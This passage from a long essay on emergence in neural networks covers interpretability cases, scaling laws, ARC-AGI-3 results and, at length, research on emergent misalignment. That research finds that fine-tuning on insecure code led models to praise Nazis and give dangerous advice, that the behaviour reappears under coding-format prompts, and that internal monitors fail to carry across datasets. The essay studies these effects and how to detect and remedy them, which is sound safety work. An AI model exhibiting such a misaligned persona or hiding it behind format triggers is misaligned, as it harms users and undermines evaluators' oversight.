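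A further test comes unusually close to Woodward's definition of screening off. The researchers again exchanged the part of the concept's representation outside J-space, but held the relevant J-space values fixed throughout the network. This time the exchange had no effect on which word the model named.

This result covers only how the model reports a concept. With its J-space suppressed, the model can still write fluently, though it struggles with complicated reasoning. It can continue a story in the past tense even though "past" never appears in its J-space, so it must be using the tense in some other form. The J-space is low-dimensional only at a given moment, since the active words come from a large vocabulary. The method looks for directions that affect the model's words, so we should expect some link with what the model reports. The contrast between 59% and 5% is more informative because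 both parts came from the same concepts.

### How many abilities have passed

The table applies the three questions of Berti and colleagues to these cases.

| Case | Low-dimensional variable | Effect of changing it | Screening off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Five angles | Changes the answers | Nearly complete |
| Othello-GPT | The state of each square | Changes the predicted moves | Not shown |
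| Planetary orbits, original network | No Newtonian force found | Nothing to change | None found |
| Grammar in BERT | Heads that follow grammatical relations | Prevents normal learning | Not shown |
| Spectrum of the weights | None identified | Not tested | Not shown |
| Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The character count, in six dimensions | Changes the line breaks | Good for ordinary text |
| J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 25 active words at a time | Changes what the model reports | Good for reporting a concept |

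Such cases are still rare. In the 2026 revision of their survey, Berti and colleagues conclude that most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues have not been tested against this standard. An untested ability may well have a compact mechanism that nobody has looked for. Researchers also tend to study tasks where they expect to find one, so the successes in the table are a poor guide to how common such mechanisms are.

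One of the better candidates for emergence in the survey is abstract pattern completion. Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences that follow a pattern such as ABA or ABB. Certain attention heads in early layers replace the tokens with abstract symbols. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of symbols, and later heads turn the predicted symbol back into a token. A simple probe identified the symbol with more than 98% accuracy, even on tokens it had not been fitted to.

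This arrangement appeared in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion weights, but not reliably in four versions of the older and smaller GPT-2, which also did badly on the task. The small models therefore lack both the ability and the mechanism. But the GPT-2 models differ from the others in training data and design as well as size, so the comparison can't show that size alone produced the mechanism.

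### Measuring emergence directly

Another approach is to calculate whether a higher-level description is better in some exact sense. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend a theory called causal emergence, which compares causes and effects at different levels. A description scores well if each state leads reliably to one next state (determinism) and different states lead to different next states (low degeneracy). For a system with n states, let H(E) be the uncertainty in bits about the next state when every starting state is equally likely, and let H(E|C) be the average uncertainty that remains once the starting state is known. The score is

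CP = (H(E) − H(E|C)) / log₂ n.

In a four-state example, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to any of those three with equal probability, and state 4 always leads back to itself. All four next states are equally likely overall, so H(E) = 2. Starting from state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and starting from state 4 leaves none, so the average is H(E|C) ≈ 1.19. The score is therefore about 0.41.

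If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into one, the merged state always leads back to itself, and so does state 4. H(E) is then 1, H(E|C) is 0 and the score is 1. By this measure, the coarse description captures the system's causes better than the detailed one.

Other measures can give different results. Computational mechanics, an older theory, measures how much information about its past a process stores. It groups together all pasts that lead to the same predictions, so states 1, 2 and 3 in this example already belong together. If the four states are equally common, the stored information is about 0.81 bits both before and after the merger, while the score for causal emergence more than doubles.

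In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) list several further measures, such as how well a large-scale variable predicts its own future, or how much information parts carry only jointly. They note that the measures are not equivalent and can rank the same system differently. They propose calling a system emergent only relative to a stated coarse-graining and a stated property that it improves. This makes disagreements easier to locate, but researchers must still decide which property matters.

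Applying these measures to a trained network is also difficult. Jansma and Hoel assume that every probability of moving from one state to another is known. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the 16 states of Hopfield's four-unit network in more than ten billion. Jansma and Hoel offer a shortcut that searches only some of these groupings. But to measure a language model, researchers would first have to decide what its states are, which requires a good idea of its internal variables.

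## What the distinction changes for predicting and controlling AI

Developers can try to control a network before there is an agreed measure of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues value high-level descriptions partly because they provide "levers for control and design", and the way a behaviour arose suggests what to try first. If training put it in, its source should lie in the training data or in the signal that rewarded some outputs over others, and developers can change those. If it arises from generic dynamics, which work the same way whatever the content, no particular example caused it, so developers can instead look for a control parameter and the threshold at which the behaviour appears. In either case, if the behaviour has an effective theory, they can monitor a few variables instead of billions of weights.

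Hopfield's memory network can need both kinds of remedy. An engineer who finds a wrong memory in it can subtract that pattern from the sum that sets the couplings. Subtraction doesn't help with the meaningless states that mix three memories, because each of the three may be correct. In 1985 Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated that random noise in the updates removes these mixtures. In a large network with few memories, they become unstable once the noise exceeds about 46% of the level that would destroy the memories themselves.

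### Scaling laws

For language models, the closest counterpart to the gas law is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's average loss on new text from its size and the amount of text it learned from. The usual form is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ,

where p is the number of weights and d the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

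The formula also tells developers how to divide a computing budget, which is proportional to p × d. If they make the model 1% larger, they have to train it on 1% less text. The second term then falls by about a% and the third rises by about b%, so the best division is the one where

aA/pᵃ = bB/dᵇ.

As the budget c grows, both terms therefore shrink by the same factor, and L − E is proportional to c^(−ab/(a+b)). If a and b are both 0.3, for example, the exponent is −0.15, and using a hundred times as much computing halves L − E.

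Like the gas law, this one holds only under certain conditions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not estimate a law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

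The link that Du and colleagues found between loss and abilities depends on keeping the training text the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that the link also holds across different architectures if the text is fixed. Under that condition, once we know a model's loss, knowing its design or size adds little to our predictions of its abilities. This no longer holds when the text changes, as Elhady and colleagues found when they trained models with and without English. We should expect this of a knowledge-in system, because models can learn different things from two texts that are equally hard to predict.

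### Forecasting individual abilities

Even when developers measure loss on a fixed text, they don't know in advance what loss a given ability requires. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or jumped. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one test of questions about short passages, one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code.

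*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found performance more predictable. Across 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights, the logarithm of accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in the amount of training compute, as long as the ratio of training tokens to weights stayed fixed. The two findings are compatible, because keeping one recipe and enlarging everything in proportion removes many of the differences that make forecasts unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that results on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

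In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the records of many publicly available models to extrapolate a new model's scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. This is the best of these results for practical forecasting, but it replaces a one-line formula with another trained network.

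These forecasts are also less reliable because of what developers do after pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that later training often draws out abilities a model already had, so models with similar computing budgets can differ widely. Developers can predict average loss with some confidence, but they should forecast each important ability separately and retest it whenever the data or later training changes.

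### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Some answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. They called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against human values.

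A second model graded the answers. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for a smaller open model specialised in code, according to Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. The 20% figure makes the effect look more general than it was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The flaws in the code did matter, though. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

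The effect is real but far from universal. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after the same kind of fine-tuning in two GPT models and two large Qwen models. Schreiber and Goldstein tested twelve open models, each with two random seeds, on a new set of 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds.

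### A few internal directions

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of features. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and only a few are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning and added each to the original model's activations to see its effect.

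The researchers found ten features that strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. The most powerful, which they called "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other features are active on sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters during pre-training. Strengthening this imitation lowers the loss in fine-tuning by making bad code more likely, but it also brings in the rest of the characters' behaviour.

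Narrowing 2.1 million features to ten is a large reduction, but the ten do not provide one effective theory of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned one open model separately on bad medical advice and on insecure code, and extracted a misalignment direction from each version. The two directions were almost unrelated. Removing the medical version's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code version's direction from the medical version raised the rate to 15.3%. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its misalignment direction throughout training on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers also rose unexpectedly, from about 24% to about 50%.

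Li and colleagues found a better predictor in the model before fine-tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the model's activations lay from their average on the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a test prompt was, the more harmful its answers tended to become after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. But when Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to a question, the answers often changed a great deal, and distance did not predict how.

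### Classifying emergent misalignment

Training gave each of the weights that produce the misaligned answers its own value, so they are not simple, interchangeable parts. Their structure also came from outside, since pre-training supplied the morally questionable characters and the 6,000 examples strengthened them. A network with no earlier training could not have learned about Nazis from Python code. By both criteria, emergent misalignment is a knowledge-in property.

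However, nothing in the fine-tuning data rewarded harmful answers to ordinary questions, so this behaviour was not a target of the training. A behaviour can therefore depend entirely on what training put in, even though nobody programmed it in the usual sense.

The evidence for an internal coarse-graining is mixed. A few features track the behaviour, and altering them changes it. But each fine-tuned model had its own mix of harmful behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes, so it is doubtful that one variable, such as the "toxic persona", captures everything in the weights that matters for predicting the behaviour.

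If we classify one property at a time, as with Hopfield's network, some of the effect may still be generic. The kind of harm depends on the training examples. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention control over people or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. The breadth of the effect may instead come from the training process. Drake and Eberstadt cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment is a lower-loss solution than misalignment confined to one subject, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for the breadth as an open question.

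### Changing the data

Because the effect depends on the training examples, the obvious remedy is to correct them. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They also reversed the misalignment by training a misaligned model further on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

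These tests used ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, then asked the eight questions with and without an added instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. That format resembles the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | With the coding instruction, 20% insecure code | With the coding instruction, 90% insecure code |
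|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The harmless data had taught the models when to behave well, without removing the bad behaviour. Training on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code had the same weakness. Like the firebreaks in Carlson and Doyle's designed forest, this training protected only against the cases it was designed for.

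*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different remedy, in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning and leave the request out when people use the model. This can also suppress misalignment on ordinary questions. But Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar in form to the request could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning.

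The practical advice is to remove bad training examples instead of diluting them, and to test a model with prompts that resemble each kind of data it was trained on.

### Changing the settings

Developers can also leave the data alone and look for a threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during fine-tuning and found that the models learned most of the skill of writing insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model they tested, had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. They could not save GPT-4o partway through fine-tuning, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the skill.

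The number of training steps is a less clean control parameter than temperature, because the model also learns more from the data in a longer run. Early stopping also does not work reliably. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but an early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like its fully trained version.

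Drake and Eberstadt compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on the same flawed code. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight freely, while the "low-rank" method allows only changes that combine a small number of patterns. On a model with 32 billion weights, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They think that a general bad character is a useful shortcut when training can make only limited changes, and that with more freedom the model can learn to write flawed code without it. This doesn't explain every result, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made more than a fifth of answers misaligned.

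### Monitoring a few variables

A developer who knows which internal features matter can watch them during training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. This looks like a useful early warning, particularly because Dubiński and colleagues could trigger misaligned answers in models trained on a mix with just 5% insecure code. The results come from different experiments, so it is only a guess that the feature was detecting the same hidden behaviour.

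Such a monitor needs checking on each new dataset. Li and colleagues' directions did not carry over from medical advice to code, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. That paper also shows how easily such experiments can mislead. A few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of the effect came from a difference in answer length.

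### Conventions among identical agents

Generic dynamics are much easier to see in groups of models than inside a single model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of one language model play a naming game, usually in groups of 24. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, shown in random order. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

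Every group settled on one letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened by round 15, and groups of 200 took about as long as groups of 24. A much simpler mathematical model, in which agents follow a short rule for remembering and dropping names, reproduces this process well. The group ends up in one of several states that the rules treat alike, as a magnet does when it cools with no external field.

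But the groups did not choose among the letters evenly. In games with just two letters, Q and M, single agents with no memory showed no measurable preference. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance, yet its groups favoured M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents respond to past games. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played those games in the opposite order chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, the average chance of choosing M had risen to about 56%, and later games strengthened the preference because M was now more likely to succeed.

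So single agents lack the bias only when their memory is empty. A researcher could find it in one agent by giving it invented memories, but with ten letters and five past games, it would be hard to know which ones to try.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. The threshold ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had settled on. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B could abandon the weaker letter without any of these agents.

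Each agent is a knowledge-in system, but the group behaves much more like a knowledge-out system. The agents are identical copies that follow the same rule, their surroundings do not contain the convention, and they earn points only when a pair agrees. The letter they settle on is a separate property that depends on the model. For example, when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because individual agents already strongly preferred it.

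This difference affects what a developer should change. A developer who wants to stop a group from settling on a single convention can reasonably change who meets whom, what agents remember or how they score, because agreement arises with every model tested. Changing which convention wins requires looking at how the particular model responds to its memories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large groups of agents had also coordinated in unexpected ways outside such games.

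### Whether safety work needs the labels

A sceptic could say that safety researchers can deal with such cases one by one and ignore the classification. Wang and colleagues found their features without it, and Schreiber and Goldstein found their safe stopping points without it too. Emergent misalignment also responds to changes in the data, the settings and the activations, so a developer who calls it knowledge-in still has to work out which of these to change.

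This is a fair objection to using the labels to choose remedies, but they are more useful for deciding how much testing is enough. Suppose a company buys a fine-tuned model that gives no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. A tester who thinks of misalignment as a general condition, like the temperature of a gas, might approve the model after sampling enough answers. If the tester instead treats it as a knowledge-in property, they would worry that training had tied the behaviour to a particular context, so they would ask to see the fine-tuning data and write test prompts that resemble it. For the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code, such prompts would have revealed a 22% misalignment rate that did not show up on the standard questions.

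If the company has instead tested one agent thoroughly and now wants to run 200 copies that talk to one another, it needs to test a group, and to vary the group's size, its rules and the number of stubborn members. Access to the training data would not be enough, and more trials of a single agent with an empty memory would miss the bias that Ashery and colleagues found.

Whoever writes a checklist has to decide which of the two tests suits a behaviour that nobody has seen before. It helps to ask whether the behaviour depends on what the model learned or on how many copies interact. The checklist itself could include both tests without mentioning knowledge-in or knowledge-out.

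## Whether emergent capability amounts to intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues treat whether a model is intelligent as a separate question from what it can do, and they don't think a longer list of skills can answer it. In their terms, a skill backed by a new internal coarse-graining is an emergent capability. Emergent intelligence is the use of such coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with few resources, often by adapting an idea from one problem to another. They summarize this as "less is more". By this definition, a system could have many emergent capabilities and still lack intelligence.

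### One idea for many problems

Their main example is the inverse square law. Light from a lamp spreads over an ever larger sphere, whose area at distance r is 4πr². If the lamp gives out light with power S, the intensity at that distance is

S / (4πr²),

so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the intensity. Sound from a small source weakens in the same way, and so do gravity and the electric force between two charges. Someone who saw no connection between the four might keep a separate table for each. With 100 distances per table, that makes 400 numbers, which one formula and a few constants can replace.

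A person who understands where the square in the formula comes from can also adapt it easily, without measuring anything. Noise from a long, straight road spreads over a cylinder, whose area grows in proportion to r, so doubling the distance only halves the noise.

A calculator may find a sine efficiently with CORDIC or with a Taylor expansion, which adds up terms that soon become tiny. A mathematician might notice that both methods start with a rough answer and keep correcting it by smaller amounts, and then try the same idea on a new function. The calculator can't compare its methods or turn one into another, so Krakauer and colleagues call it capable but not intelligent. They add that gifted mathematicians are typically rather poor calculators.

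Emergence is part of their account of human intelligence because people discover effective theories and think with them. Everyday psychology is one such theory. If Anna wants milk and believes the shop is open, a friend who knows nothing about her neurons can predict that she will go there.

In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues considered emergent intelligence unproven in language models. They argued that developers had trained the models for benchmark scores rather than efficiency, and that the models used a great deal of energy. They also cited Anthropic researchers who had found enormously complicated mechanisms behind even simple answers. This last point is weak, because a neuron-by-neuron account of a person adding two numbers would be enormously complicated too.

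### Learning from a short explanation

People can pass on an economical idea in a few words, and Krakauer and colleagues see this as a sign of understanding. They cite as evidence *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (*Nature*, 2024), a study of epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Courellis (2025) gives a longer account in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*.

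Each of the 17 patients saw four images, one at a time, and learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for each. Every 15 to 32 trials, without warning, the correct button switched for all four images. A patient who relearns each image separately makes about four errors after every switch, while one who realises that there are two sets of rules needs only one error to infer that the other three answers have switched too.

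After a first session of about 19 minutes, the researchers explained this structure to the patients during a break averaging four minutes. The second session used new images. Twelve patients learned the individual answers well enough in both sessions for Courellis to compare them. Three had already worked out the two sets of rules for themselves, five began to use them after the explanation, and four never did.

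In the five patients who benefited from the explanation, the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, now represented the current set of rules in a way that carried over from one image to another. A simple formula fitted to distinguish the two sets of rules on some images also worked on the rest. The share of hippocampal neurons whose activity tracked the rules rose from 8% to 18%. Courellis found no such representation in the four patients who had heard the same explanation but never used the rules.

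Krakauer and colleagues contrast these patients with monkeys, which they say reach the same neural organisation only through laborious training. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded a similar representation in monkeys doing a similar task. But *The shape of our thoughts*, an article by the team behind the human study, points out that the monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings began, so the comparison doesn't show how long a monkey needs to develop this representation. The human study also lacked a group that practised for a second session without the explanation, and some of the five patients might have improved anyway. The contrast is still fair in one respect, because a monkey can't be taught the rules through a four-minute explanation.

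Bernardi and colleagues also found the representation in simulated neural networks, so it is not unique to brains. Krakauer and colleagues are more interested in how it arises, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this effect of instruction in a language model. Researchers could look for it by giving a model the same task and comparing its activations before and after a written explanation. The explanation would not change the model's weights, but the patients' recordings also measured neurons' activity, not the connections between them.

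### Kilov's reply

Kilov (2026) objects in *Emergence is Overrated* that by this standard most human problem-solving would not count as intelligent. He argues that people rarely carry a general idea from one field to another, and that experts mostly rely on a huge store of patterns from their own field.

His best-known evidence is the radiation problem, which Gick and Holyoak gave to volunteers in 1980. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The volunteers had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups along several roads at once. Kilov reports these results:

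| Experiment | Told to use the story? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | 100% |
| II | Yes | 76%, including partial solutions |
| IV | No | 20% (3 of 15 people) |
| V | No | 35–43% |

In Experiment IV, perhaps only one of the three people who succeeded had noticed the analogy unprompted. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the drop from 76% to 20% does not precisely measure the hint's effect.

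Even a hint may not be enough when the solution takes some work. In 1991 Novick and Holyoak taught students to solve a problem about arranging plants by finding a common multiple. A similar problem asks for the smallest number of plants, above one, that leaves one over in rows of four or of six (the answer is 13). The students then had to apply the method to problems about marching bands and packets of cookies. Only 50–68% succeeded, even after being told which numbers corresponded.

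Kilov finds the same narrowness in experts. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than weaker players do, but Chase and Simon showed in 1973 that most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. In a 2007 study of surgeons, only earlier practice on a keyhole surgery simulator predicted their scores on it. Their years of experience and the number of keyhole operations they had performed were unrelated to their scores. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expertise can even be a disadvantage. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker players did.

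Kilov also discusses a 1998 chess match in which Garry Kasparov and his opponent both had computer assistance. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten the same opponent 4–0 a month earlier. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's superiority had come mainly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly, which the computers now did for both players. This explanation is plausible, but six games against one opponent are weak evidence.

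Kilov argues that if all this counts as intelligence in people, then to be consistent, we must accept it as intelligence in machines. He imagines an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of separate modules with no general idea connecting them. One module diagnoses eye disease, another plans deliveries, and another reads contracts. He thinks such a system would have general intelligence, and that language models may already be on the way to it.

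### Whether people meet the definition

Kilov accepts that the inverse square law and similar unifications in science are genuine cases of emergent intelligence. His evidence therefore shows that people seldom meet the definition, which could still be correct. To refute it, he must also claim that expert skill like Kasparov's is intelligence in the relevant sense. Krakauer and colleagues could call such skill an outstanding capability instead. Kilov would answer that this excludes most of what people admire as intelligent, which is a good reason not to use the plain word "intelligence" for such a rare achievement.

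Some of his evidence also fits the view of Krakauer and colleagues rather well. In the radiation problem, most people didn't notice that a military story was relevant to a medical problem, but a few words telling them to use it were enough for them to adapt the military plan. Krakauer and colleagues regard such brief instruction as typical of human intelligence. The hint doesn't always work, though, since the students with the common multiples problem did worse.

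The chess result can be interpreted in two ways. A master who sees a position as a few familiar patterns of pieces has compressed it, and compression works only when there are regularities to use. Random positions have few regularities, so the master's advantage should shrink whether or not the patterns are a sign of intelligence. But the patterns are useful only in chess, and a master needs thousands of them, which supports Kilov's claim that experts do "more with more".

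The surgical evidence is weaker than it looks. Kilov cites another 2007 study in which simulator scores poorly predicted performance on patients. If simulators measure surgical skill badly, experienced surgeons may do no better on them simply because the task is too unlike surgery.

Kilov suggests that scientists who make several unifying discoveries may just be lucky. He compares them to people who toss a coin 20 times and get 15 or more heads, and says that about ten in ten thousand would do so by chance. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point because chance would produce even more seemingly exceptional people than he thought. However, an idea is just as useful if its discoverer was lucky. A student who learns the inverse square law can apply it to light and sound either way.

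The archipelago also leaves out how people acquire new skills. A surgeon who takes up bridge starts as a beginner but can learn the game without anybody building a bridge module. When a problem belongs to none of the archipelago's islands, somebody has to add another one. A system that could add its own islands after a few examples would be much closer to what Krakauer and colleagues want, but Kilov's description doesn't include this ability.

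His reply weakens their contrast with human beings. Most of the volunteers in Experiment IV failed to apply a story about a fortress to a problem about a tumour, so the same failure doesn't distinguish a language model from them. A fair test has to compare models with what people actually do under the same conditions.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Krakauer and colleagues say that their view of intelligence is similar to that of François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests. The tests are meant to reward learning something new with little effort, and the *Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, plots each model's score against its cost. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, places a model in small, unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out as it plays.

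When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to figures it revised in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. These results agreed with the 2025 verdict, because models that could write working software failed at games designed to be new to them.

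Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model keep notes of its own choosing. With a different harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

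The weights were the same in both runs, so Astra did not know more about games in the second. The gap between the scores shows how much depends on whether a model can keep using what it has already worked out. OpenAI had noticed this earlier with another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* credits that improvement to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its context. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

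People also remember their earlier thoughts while playing, so the second harness doesn't give Astra an unfair advantage over them, but it does distort comparisons between models. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

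Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues saw "little reason" to expect language models to be intelligent. A model that learns unfamiliar games in fewer steps than most people is a good reason to reconsider that view, although ARC Prize warns, according to Live Science, that closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world.

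### Few actions and few ideas

"Less" can refer to actions, energy or ideas, and ARC-AGI-3 directly measures only actions. People almost certainly still use less energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so 40 hours of play would take 0.8 kilowatt-hours, worth perhaps 15 cents. If only 1% of the $19,000 paid for electricity, Astra used more than a thousand times as much. This is a rough estimate, but even a considerable error would not close the gap.

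The number of ideas is harder to judge from a score. A player may need few actions because a few general ideas cover every game, or because training included so many games that almost any new one resembles a familiar one. Kilov explains human expertise in the second way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on earlier versions of the test, similarly concluded that the reasoning of leading models remained limited by the knowledge they had acquired, and warned of new forms of benchmark contamination.

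A model may also rely on knowledge from its training data to win a game released after that data ends. OpenAI mentions that a user showed Sol winning a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the period covered by Sol's training data. The game is a sequel, so Sol may have learned much of what it needed from texts about the first game.

A network's small size is also weak evidence that it has general ideas. The 2025 report describes networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining that performed competitively on ARC puzzles. They do a lot with very few weights, but without broader training they have little to apply to other problems, and Krakauer and colleagues require an intelligent system to solve a broad range of problems.

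Astra's notes are more informative than its score. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. These notes look much more like a reusable theory than a list of successful moves. The run with the standard harness may be better evidence, even though its score was lower, because the notes had to hold more of what the model had learned. Researchers could test whether the notes guide the model's play by changing one rule and seeing whether its moves change to match.

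Such a result would be evidence that the model has a good theory of one game, but intelligence in this sense also requires using the same idea elsewhere. To test this, researchers could adapt Gick and Holyoak's experiment by letting a model learn one game, then giving it another that looks different but depends on an altered form of the same idea. If the model needs fewer actions than a copy that first played an unrelated game, it has probably reused something from the first game. Human players should take the same test, with and without a hint, since many may miss the connection too.
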